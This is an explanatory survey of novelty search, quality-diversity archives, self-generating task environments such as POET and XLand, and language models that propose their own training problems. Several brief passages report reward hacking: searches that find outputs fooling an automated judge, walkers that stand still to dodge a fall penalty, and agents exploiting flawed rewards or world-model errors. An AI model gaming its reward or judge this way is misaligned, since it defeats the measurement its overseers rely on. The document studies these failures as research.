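Novelty search scores a robot without using the goal, but the designers chose the descriptor with the goal in mind. Recording where a robot stops makes sense because the task is to reach a place. If the descriptor had recorded the direction the robot faced at the end, a robot could have produced every possible behaviour by turning on the spot.

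Lehman and Stanley tried several other descriptors in the hard maze. Dividing the maze into a grid and recording only the robot's final square made little difference until the grid was very coarse. Even with 16 squares, the search found a solution after 117,107 robots on average. But when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor treats all robots at the same distance from the goal as identical, so a robot in a dead end can make one on the correct route score as less novel.

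Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured this effect in a simpler task. Each candidate was a list of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, all starting in one corner. The task was to move the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three points had no effect on success. They ran the search 70 times with each descriptor and stopped a run after two million candidates.

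| What the descriptor recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| All four points | 29 of 70 runs failed |
| Three points | 21 of 70 runs failed |
| The first point only | 63,440 candidates on average |
| The first point, with the grid folded along the line from start to goal | 27,427 candidates on average |
| The first point, with the grid folded along the other diagonal | 64 of 70 runs failed |

Irrelevant features slow the search by making it spend time on differences that don't matter. The two folds both halve the number of distinct behaviours, but they have opposite effects. Folding along the line from start to goal merges each position with its mirror image, which is equally far from the goal. Folding along the other diagonal gives the goal the same descriptor as the start, so once a point crosses the middle of the grid, further progress only produces descriptors the search has already seen.

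Sensible guesses about descriptors can also be wrong. In a third maze, shaped like a star, recording only each robot's final position made the search much slower than recording eight positions along the way. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspected that many robots got stuck in the narrow corridors, so robots with different routes and prospects stopped in nearly the same place. They concluded that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem.

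That is too pessimistic for many tasks. They also point out that the designer of a descriptor needs to know which features of behaviour matter, but not how they lead to success. In a maze, for example, anyone can see that location matters without knowing the way through. The objection is stronger for an AI system meant to improve in general, because nobody knows a short list of numbers that captures every useful difference between two programs. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes the related point that what novelty search explores depends on the beliefs of the person who chose the descriptor.

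### Too many ways to be different

The mazes' outer walls limited how many different places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze, the success rate of novelty search fell from 39 runs in 40 to 5 in 100. Rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better in the opened maze.

On another task with a much larger space of solutions, selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness, although novelty still helped keep an ordinary search diverse. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) acknowledges that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. Software is nearly unrestricted, because a program that rewrites its own code can behave in endless new ways just by printing different text.

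A long descriptor does not always create this problem. Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times during each trial, which gave 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze about as quickly as before. They attributed this to NEAT, which tries simple behaviours first. Kistemaker and Whiteson instead attributed it to the maze, where a robot's earlier positions were closely correlated with its final one, so the extra numbers seldom made similar robots look different. In the medium maze the correlation was weaker, and recording eight positions slowed the search.

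One remedy is minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2010. Any candidate that fails a set requirement gets a novelty score of zero, however unusual it is. In the maze with missing walls, for example, any robot that stops outside the original outline could score zero. According to Kistemaker and Whiteson, Lehman and Stanley showed that such requirements can speed up the search by using knowledge of the task to shrink the space of behaviours.

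The designers have to supply that knowledge, and they can easily set the requirement too high. If no early candidate meets it, every candidate scores zero and selection becomes random. A requirement can also remove stepping stones. If two-legged robots must walk one metre to qualify, the search can't build on an unusual way of falling that would have led to a better gait.

### After the search has been everywhere

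The experiments so far stopped when a robot reached the goal or the run hit its limit. Whether novelty search could keep improving something depends on what it does after it has found every kind of behaviour its descriptor can distinguish.

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argued in *Novelty Search* that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. Candidates in crowded areas score low and those in empty areas score high, so the candidates spread out until they are about equally dense everywhere. This is useful because a programmer cannot sample behaviours directly. Randomly chosen neural networks mostly produce a few common behaviours, such as driving into the nearest wall, so finding networks that do anything else requires a search.

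The uniform-sampling account explains why novelty search does well in small spaces and badly in large ones. If the goal takes up 1% of the behaviours that robots can reach, about one candidate in 100 will hit it once the search has spread out evenly. If success requires each of ten independent features to fall within a particular tenth of its range, only one behaviour in ten billion succeeds.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, ran novelty search for 1,000 generations in the hard maze and two other tasks, including pushing a ball with a robotic arm. They divided the robot's or ball's possible final positions into 2,500 cells. At intervals they made thousands of mutated copies of each candidate, solely to see where the copies would end up. Together, the copies from the whole population soon reached every accessible cell.

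After that, new candidates kept replacing old ones and landing far from their parents, but the search found nothing new at the resolution of the grid. No area is ever covered perfectly evenly, so places the search had not visited for a while became relatively novel again, and it returned to them.

One useful property, evolvability, did last. Doncieux and colleagues measured it as how widely and evenly a candidate's mutated copies spread over the space. It rose under novelty search and stayed high, because candidates whose copies travel far are more likely to have one land somewhere neglected. After the researchers restarted the population at random, evolvability soon recovered if they kept updating the set of behaviours used for comparison, but stayed low if they stopped.

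This gain is useful because a population that can quickly reach any part of a maze can adapt if the goal moves. But it is limited, because a candidate's mutated copies cannot cover more than the whole maze. Other researchers had found poor evolvability in walking robots and in mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that good solutions to such tasks are fragile, so most mutated copies fail, and that novelty search discards a good candidate before it has produced enough copies for one to succeed.

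Lehman and Stanley meant the archive to prevent the search from backtracking. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that backtracking is often desirable, and that a main effect of the archive is to correct for biases that make some behaviours easier to reach than others. A badly chosen limit on the archive's size can make the search cycle through old behaviours, according to *BR-NS* (2021). But with the archive limited to 250 entries, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs.

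A finer grid would make the search look open-ended for longer. Lehman and Stanley point out that a robot could keep stopping at slightly different coordinates forever, and that each new place could count as a new task. They accept that this would not impress human observers, because the robot would still only be driving to another spot in the same maze. Producing anything else would require changing the maze, the robot or the descriptor.

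### Language models as judges of novelty

A language model might recognise important differences that no hand-written descriptor would capture. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) used one to screen out learnable training tasks that were only minor variations on old ones.

*Creative Exploration with Reasoning LLMs* describes a search closer to the original algorithm. A language model gets a summary of the current population and a randomly chosen creative strategy, then produces new items, such as descriptions for an image generator. The program converts each result into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items, and uses it to measure novelty. The evolved images varied more in style and colour than the baseline images, and novelty had not levelled off after 60 generations in any of the domains tested.

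The experiment ran for only sixty generations and did not test whether the later items were better at anything. The embedding is also a fixed descriptor, although much richer than a pair of coordinates. The image generator is another limit, since a new description adds nothing if the generator cannot draw it.

Automatic judging is also improving. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) scores models' practical problem-solving, research ideas and creative writing for novelty, diversity and task success, and reports that the scores are reliable. But the outputs it scores did not come from a search for high scores. A search that rewards a judge's score will also find outputs that fool the judge, as probably happened when AI models ran Picbreeder and filled part of their archives with patterns people could not interpret.

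## Experiments that collect many different good solutions

Novelty search gives no credit for refining a solution, so a robot that reaches a familiar corner of a maze twice as fast scores no higher. Rewarding speed alone is also flawed, because it makes very different designs compete on one scale. Lehman and Stanley compared this to racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers. Quality-diversity algorithms make each candidate compete only with similar ones and return the whole collection of winners.

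### One winner per cell

The most popular of these algorithms is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor and divides each of its numbers into ranges, which splits the possible behaviours into cells. Each cell keeps the best candidate of its kind. After storing some random candidates, the program repeats three steps:

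1. Pick a random occupied cell and copy its candidate with random changes.
2. Test the copy to get its score and its descriptor, which determines its cell.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose a search for fast robots sorts them into a two-by-two grid by whether they are short or tall and light or heavy. It starts with one short, light robot that has a speed of 2.

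| Round | Parent | Copy | What happens | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, light (speed 2) | Short, heavy (speed 1) | Fills an empty cell | 50% | 3 |
| 2 | Short, heavy (speed 1) | Tall, heavy (speed 3) | Fills an empty cell | 75% | 6 |
| 3 | Tall, heavy (speed 3) | Short, light (speed 5) | Replaces the robot with speed 2 | 75% | 9 |
| 4 | Short, light (speed 5) | Tall, heavy (speed 2) | Loses to the robot with speed 3 | 75% | 9 |

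*Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a candidate, and the *QD-score* is the sum of all the stored scores. The fastest robot descends from a heavy one with a speed of only 1. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded that ancestor. The cell for tall, light robots may stay empty forever, because no such robot can walk or because the search never finds one.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". The descriptor recorded how much wiring a network used and how far it was divided into separate modules. With the same number of tests, MAP-Elites covered more of the map and found better individual networks than an ordinary objective-based search, random sampling and an older quality-diversity algorithm. It did so even though only the objective-based search concentrated on finding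 the single best network. The best networks often had ancestors in distant parts of the map, so networks of one kind had served as stepping stones to others. These results were preliminary, and Mouret and Clune planned to redo the experiments.

### A stored map of ways to walk

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used such an archive to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. The descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells. The search tried millions of gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot and stored about 13,000.

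When damage slowed the real robot, it tried the stored gait that seemed most promising, measured its speed, and adjusted its predictions for similar gaits. It stopped once a gait reached 90% of the best speed it still predicted for any gait on the map. The 240 experiments covered the intact robot, four kinds of damage and a makeshift repair. After damage, a standard hand-designed gait moved the robot at only 0.03 to 0.05 metres a second, while the gaits the robot chose typically reached 0.17 to 0.24. Finding one took about a minute and eight trials. A standard optimiser that directly searched the controller's 36 settings found no working gait.

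The variety proved useful in a way the original search had not measured. A gait that hardly uses the middle-left leg becomes especially valuable when that leg breaks. But the robot has nothing else to try if none of its stored gaits works. Momennejad and Raileanu see this reliance on replaying stored skills as the weakness of such systems.

### Go-Explore and the Atari games

Around 2020, some Atari games were still standard examples of problems that learning programs could not explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tackled these games with Go-Explore, which stores situations instead of designs. It shrinks each screen image until similar screens look identical, and treats each shrunken image as a cell. It then picks a stored situation, restores the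 game to that point, and makes random moves from there. It adds a cell for each new situation it reaches, and replaces the stored route to a known situation when it finds a better one.

After further training on the best routes, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,618. On Pitfall it averaged 6,954, while earlier programs had scored nothing under the same rules. Another experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from returning to stored situations. In it, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. Another program, which was rewarded for visiting rarely seen cells and used the same cells as Go-Explore, never completed the task, even with 50 times as much experience.

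Go-Explore also ran out of things to discover in these games. When the researchers defined the cells by room and position, it found all 255 rooms of Pitfall, and its trained players came close to the maximum score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player's score could keep rising after it had solved the game. Ecoffet and colleagues considered the game completely solved at the end of level 3, but one trained player often passed 40 million points once they removed the time limit.

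### Proofs that variety can speed up a search

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with a search that selects candidates only by their objective score. Both searches mutate candidates in the same way and can store the same number of them. The objective-only search always discards the worst candidate, whatever its kind.

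One of their problems amounts to placing guards in a building. The building has 11 junctions in its west wing and 19 in its east wing, and a corridor joins every western junction to every eastern one. A guard at a junction can watch all the corridors that meet there. Eleven guards in the west wing can watch all 209 corridors, but eleven in the east wing can watch only 121. Moving one guard from east to west lowers that total to 119, and at least four must move to raise it above 121. If all of a search's candidates have eleven guards in the east, the search is therefore stuck until a single mutation moves that many.

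MAP-Elites has a separate cell for each number of guards. A single guard does better in the west, where it watches 19 corridors instead of 11, and the search can then add western guards one at a time. Arrangements with few guards are poor solutions, but the search can reach the best one by building on them.

The general theorem covers problems in which a search must choose up to k of n items, adding an item never hurts, and each item adds less to a larger set. On these problems, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value after an average number of tests that grows no faster than n²(log n + k). On some of them, the objective-only search needs exponentially many tests on average to get much beyond half the best value.

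The theorem depends on a well-chosen descriptor. Qian and colleagues used the number of items, which lets MAP-Elites imitate a method already known to work, adding the most useful item each time. The exponential average running time comes from rare runs in which every candidate ends up in the same trap and escaping takes extremely long. The proof therefore shows that discarding weak candidates can greatly increase the average running time, though not that a typical objective-only run fails. This supports the use of archives by coding agents that rewrite themselves.

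### Why a standard archive fills up

If no robot in the two-by-two grid can go faster than 10, the QD-score can never exceed 40. Any fixed grid has a similar limit, equal to the number of cells multiplied by the highest possible score. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) measures performance by the time needed to fill every cell and the time needed to find the best candidate for each. After that, an open-ended search would have no cells left to fill and no candidates left to improve.

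Recent systems show signs of this limit. In *HMACE* (2026), language models wrote problem-solving methods for an archive whose coverage levelled off. The plateau came earlier and was lower on two tasks, bin packing and the travelling salesman problem. In a program-evolving system described in a second 2026 paper, coverage grew quickly and then fluctuated, while the average best score per cell stayed stable. That paper, *TurboEvolve*, suggests that the search was still refining its solutions, but a stable average is weak evidence of that.

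A richer representation can delay the point at which a search stops improving. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), one sound could occupy every cell where it beat the current occupant, so the first sound filled the whole archive and only quality could improve after that. With a simple encoding, nearly all the sounds that still held cells at the end had appeared between about 150,000 and 250,000 iterations. When the encoding could also evolve sound-processing components, new winning sounds kept appearing throughout the second half of the run.

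Some runs stop too early to show a limit. *EliteReplay* (2026) used MAP-Elites to collect varied solutions for training a language model, and the number of occupied cells in its archive rose from 1,132 to 2,708 over eight rounds. It also compared the archive with plain repeated sampling, with 72,000 attempts for each. Two solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time when they came from the archive, compared with 45.5% for plain sampling.

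### The cost of a more detailed map

Designers could postpone the end by recording more features, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature is divided into five ranges, two features make 25 cells, six make 15,625 and twelve make about 244 million. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) calculated in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* that 50 features with only two ranges each would need 4,096 terabytes of memory just to keep track of the cells.

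Another experiment tested a remedy on a simulated six-legged robot. The remedy spreads a fixed number of cells, here 10,000, evenly over the space, regardless of the number of features.

| Features | Cells in the ordinary grid | Best speed with the ordinary grid (m/s) | Best speed with 10,000 cells (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 24 | about 17 million | 0.16 | 0.44 |
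| 36 | about 69 billion | too large to run | 0.44 |

The ordinary grid got worse because MAP-Elites picks its parents at random from the whole archive. When there are millions of cells, almost any candidate can land in an empty one and become a parent, so there is little pressure to walk faster. Fixing the number of cells restores that pressure but again limits how many solutions the archive can hold.

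### Descriptors that the search learns

Another approach is to learn which differences matter during the search. *Loreley* (2026) evolves whole software projects and repeatedly recalculates its descriptor from the main differences among the versions produced so far. In one run on the compression program Zstandard, 22 of the 51 candidates admitted to the archive would have been in different cells under the final descriptor. A version that counted as a new kind early in the run might therefore not have counted as one later.

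Under the final descriptor, 167 versions from the run also fell into just 13 of the archive's 64 cells. The empty cells didn't mean there was much left to discover. The researchers warn that coverage alone doesn't show whether a descriptor separates candidates that will lead to different improvements.

### Archives without a grid

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) had language models write stories about a spy and a politician, rate their quality, and place them in a grid by genre, from romance to horror, and by ending, from happy to tragic. The method filled more of the grid with good stories than searches that ignored diversity, and human judges agreed reasonably well with the models. But the researchers had set the grid in advance, so this archive could fill up like any other.

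*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) evolves strategies for competitive games and stores them in an archive that isn't divided into cells. The system adds a new strategy if it is different enough from those already in the archive. Otherwise, the new strategy competes with its nearest neighbour, and the better one stays. The archive can therefore grow without a preset limit. The system finds neighbours by comparing embeddings, and the researchers propose retraining the embedding model during the search so that it can learn new kinds of difference.

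Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026) tested a similar archive in *QD-Rec*, which recommends companies to buy, customers to target, or papers and books to read. Each entry pairs an item with a written reason for choosing it. One language model writes the reason, and another decides whether the entry is new compared with its three nearest neighbours. A new entry joins the archive automatically, while any other must beat its nearest neighbour to get in. After 1,000 proposals, the archive for a researcher interested in open-endedness held about 730 papers, and one of takeover targets for Disney held about 214 companies.

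The archives were still growing when the experiments ended, and where a language model scored the entries, their average quality generally rose. But the same model scored both novelty and quality, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases. When the scores were real readers' ratings of books, the full method did no better on quality than simpler versions.

Diversity, measured as the average difference between two entries, changed little after about the first 100 proposals. Ishida and colleagues think that later entries mostly filled gaps within the range the archive already covered. That is plausible, but the measure can't confirm it, because the average would also stay flat if each new entry differed from the old ones as much as the old ones differed from one another.

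The items came from finite pools, the largest with 17,511 papers. Ishida and colleagues argue that the search is still open-ended because there is no limit to the reasons for choosing an item. But none of the full method's final archives contained the same item twice, so the experiment did not test whether new reasons alone could keep an archive growing.

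## Simulated worlds that generate their own challenges

A quality-diversity archive fills up partly because the task never changes. To address this, Clune proposed an environment generator, which creates new tasks as its learners improve. Researchers have built several of these generators, and some ran long enough to show where they begin to produce new tasks more slowly.

### Obstacle courses and walkers that develop together

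Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) described one of the first in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Its tasks are two-dimensional obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A small neural network controls a two-legged walker, which earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats these steps:

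1. *New courses.* At intervals, it copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and randomly changes the obstacles. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
2. *Filter.* It discards a new course if that walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
3. *Training.* It trains each walker on its own course by testing 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifting the weights towards the copies that did better.
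4. *Transfer.* At intervals, it tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, at once or after a little training, a copy of the visitor takes over.
5. *Retirement.* When there are too many active courses (more than 20 in the main experiments), it retires the oldest.

In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349, while the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. About half of all attempts to replace a course's current walker with one from another course succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched off these transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses, whose stumps, gaps and roughness were at least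 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times those of a standard benchmark.

New walkers also trained directly on three courses that POET had created and solved. Their best scores in five attempts at each course were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. They learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. The score was deceptive in the same way as closeness to the goal in a maze.

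Wang and colleagues did better when they started walkers on flat ground and gradually made the obstacles harder, working towards a course that POET had solved. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had used on the ancestors of that course and its walker. This approach often worked for the easiest of three classes of difficult course, but fell well short on the other two.

That budget leaves out the rest of POET's population, which POET also had to train because nobody could know in advance which courses would be useful. Wang and colleagues also chose the targets from courses POET had solved, so the comparison could not reveal courses on which direct training would have won. The comparison is good evidence that a varied set of tasks can produce skills that direct training misses, but not that POET can solve any task it is given.

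### Counting new courses that get solved

POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the range of stump heights, and each number had a maximum. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, much as Picbreeder's networks returned colours. The network can keep growing, so in theory it can describe a landscape of any shape.

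The old novelty measure compared obstacle sizes, which no longer made sense, so the new one compares how the walkers rank on each course. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, but the order among high stumps is C, A, B because C walks with one leg raised. If first, second and third place count as 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the distance between the two courses is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22. A bumpier course that leaves the order unchanged is at distance 0 from the flat one, even if it looks very different.

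To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the walkers produced so far in the run, including retired ones, and some walker later solves it. The measure therefore excludes impossible courses and those that existing walkers find trivial.

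The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's rose almost in a straight line for 60,000 rounds, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. One such run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

The two systems differed in several ways, but the new encoding probably explains most of the gap in their results. With the old encoding, the new novelty measure and a stricter transfer rule had each changed the amount of computation but left the range and difficulty of courses about the same. The old encoding allowed only a few regular kinds of obstacle, so POET ran out of different courses to make.

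Enhanced POET slowed for another reason. As its courses became harder, walkers needed more training before those courses could produce new ones. Wang and colleagues expect the count to stop rising eventually, when no new courses remain that this walker could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the simple world and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded.

ANNECS also doesn't measure how broadly skilled any one agent is, because it only counts tasks. Enhanced POET's walkers tended to specialise in particular kinds of course, so a rising count could simply reflect more specialists.

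### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's filter depends on somebody choosing suitable limits, such as 50 and 300. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general rule in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In unsupervised environment design, people supply an environment with adjustable features, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a program chooses the settings. Their program looks for high regret:

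regret = best achievable score − learner's score

Suppose a learner scores more for reaching a goal quickly and nothing for failing to reach it:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Room with one wall | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimised the learner's score would not favour the long maze over the impossible one. A generator that maximises regret picks the room with one wall, the easiest task that the learner does badly. Once the learner has mastered that room, the long maze has the highest regret.

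The best achievable score is usually unknown, so in PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues used the score of a second agent, the antagonist, instead. The generator and the antagonist are trained to widen the gap between the two agents' scores, which serves as the estimate of regret, while the learner is trained to narrow it. If the antagonist cannot solve the long maze either, the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward for producing that maze.

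Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's learner solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. A learner trained against a generator that minimised its score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and one trained on random layouts solved neither.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, by Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), combines regret with POET's approach of building on earlier tasks. Their method, ACCEL, stores high-regret tasks and makes small edits to them. In the room with one wall, an extra block might cut the learner's score from 0.2 to 0.1 without affecting the best route. Regret would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, and ACCEL would keep the new room. A block that sealed off the goal would reduce regret to 0, and ACCEL would discard the room.

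ACCEL's learner succeeded 53% of the time on mazes far larger than those in training, compared with 25% for the next best method, which stored random high-regret mazes without editing them. ACCEL also generated obstacle courses about as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% as many simulated steps. But ACCEL trains one generalist, which solved only 12% of new courses in the hardest class, while POET's specialists each had to learn only one course.

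### When regret misleads

Regret can stay high where there is nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. A learner reaches a T-junction with no clue about whether the goal is to the left or the right. The correct turn scores 1 and the wrong one −1, so a guess averages 0 and regret is 1. The learner could still improve on some ordinary mazes, but these score at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. A generator that always picks the task with the highest regret will therefore offer T-junctions forever. Beukman and colleagues propose holding the learner's behaviour on such tasks constant, setting the tasks aside and repeating the process with the rest.

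Practical estimates of regret introduce their own errors. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common estimates on 2,500 simulated navigation tasks. One did not correlate with whether a task was at the edge of the learner's ability. The other correlated weakly, but was so noisy that it often prioritized tasks the learner had already mastered.

They used "learnability" instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. A task that the learner solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. Training on high-learnability tasks beat the regret-based methods in all four of their test domains. However, *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learnability also gives zero to difficult tasks that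 are possible but that the learner has not yet solved. The learner may need those tasks as stepping stones.

A recent comparison suggests that none of these rules is reliably better than a simple ladder of difficulty. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) tested fourteen ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. One was the ladder, a standard engineering method that moves a robot to harder ground when it succeeds at least half the time and to easier ground when it travels less than half the commanded distance. The ladder was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of 20 comparisons. The same was true of ACCEL in 11 comparisons and of uniformly random terrain in none.

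Eight numbers described every terrain, so the experiment could not show the advantage of a generator that invents new kinds of obstacle. But within the training budget, the learners reached their limit before the generators ran out of challenges. On the hardest random terrains, the best method solved 43.5% with one robot, 19.1% with another and at most 5% with the other three.

### XLand and the month-long horizon

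DeepMind's XLand, introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), has a much larger space of tasks. A program assembles each three-dimensional world from ready-made tiles, then adds one to three players and objects in three colours and four shapes. It builds goals from simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. Hide and seek, for instance, needs only "see the opponent" for one player and "not be seen by the opponent" for the other.

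A few such parts give many combinations. Three colours and four shapes make 12 kinds of object, so a goal that requires two different kinds to be near each other can take 66 forms. A goal that requires three of those pairings at once can take 45,760 forms, but in all of them the player has to put objects next to other objects.

The agents trained on 700,000 games, and a generator kept changing the mix as they improved. Ordinary training on a fixed mix failed. The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, and played Capture the Flag reasonably well without training on it. In unfamiliar situations, it often experimented until it recognised that it had reached its goal. Unlike POET's specialists, it had skills that applied beyond a single game.

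For the next agent, AdA, DeepMind added rules that change the world during play. For example, if a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent may not know the rule and must find it by trial and error. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) puts the number of possible tasks at over 10^40. AdA trained on tasks at the edge of its ability, chosen partly by estimated regret. It then adapted to new tasks written by people about as quickly as trained human players, using its memory of a few attempts and without further changes to its network's weights.

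This agent's novelty levelled off after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period. They attribute the plateau to both the task space and the size of the network.

AdA had not run out of tasks. An agent that tried a billion new tasks every second for a month would get through fewer than 10^16 of the 10^40 possible tasks. Hughes and colleagues give a lower figure of 25 billion task variants, possibly because AdA trained on a sample prepared in advance, but getting through even that many in a month would mean trying nearly 10,000 new tasks a second. The more likely problem is that later tasks were mostly new combinations of familiar objects, rules and relations, so AdA learned little from them.

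Network size may have mattered too. The Adaptive Agents Team found that AdA adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks.

### Worlds written as code or learned from recordings

One way to free a generator from a fixed set of building blocks is to let it write the world itself. OMNI, the task filter by Zhang and colleagues, worked within worlds that people had already built. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write each task as code, including the simulated surroundings and the reward. In principle, it can create any task that a computer can simulate. Later systems that generate tasks as running programs include *SPADE* (2026).

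This removes the particular limit that stopped the original POET, because no list of stumps and gaps restricts what the generator can write. It leaves several others:

- The language model still proposes only the kinds of program it tends to write.
- A simulator with solid objects but no chemistry cannot teach chemistry unless the generated code adds it correctly.
- The reward must match the task. If the code for "stack the blocks" checks only the height of the top block, an agent could learn to throw it.
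- The learner still has to master each task. A walker with four motors cannot learn to pick things up, however inventive the generator is.

Choosing between tasks also remains difficult. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, a criterion that doesn't reject near-copies of old tasks. OMNI's filter can reject them, but it has the weaknesses of any language model used as a judge.

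Learned world models remove the need to write a simulator. A neural network learns from recordings to predict what an agent would observe after each action, and an agent can then train inside those predictions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a user or an agent can explore for a few minutes. Such a model can show splashing water or moving crowds without anyone having programmed them.

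The model's range still depends on what it has learned from the recordings. It can recombine what they contain, but its prediction for an experiment that nobody has recorded is only a guess, and an agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes with strategies that would fail in the real world. Retraining the model on new observations could correct those mistakes, but the new information would then come from the real world. People or another model must also decide what the agent should try to do in the simulated world.

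So these generators have probably moved the limit a long way without removing it. A much longer test of a system that writes its own worlds could provide stronger evidence. It would repeat Enhanced POET's count with a single agent that keeps its old skills while learning new ones, and record how much training each new task takes.

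## Language models that write their own training tasks

OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to write training worlds for a separate agent. A language model can also write problems for itself, try to solve them and train on the results, which changes its weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changing a model's weights from changing the scaffold around it. If this kind of self-training worked indefinitely, a model could keep improving without people writing new problems for it.

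### How the loop works

There are two roles: a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model play both roles with problems about short Python programs. The solver might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. For the first two kinds of problem, each training step works like this:

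1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program twice. It discards the problem if the program crashes or the outputs differ, and otherwise records the output.
3. The solver tries the problem several times, and the computer checks each answer by running code.
4. The solver earns a point for each correct answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solver's success rate.
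5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The proposer's reward is 0.5 if the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, and 0.875 if it succeeds in one. The reward is therefore highest for problems the solver can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty.

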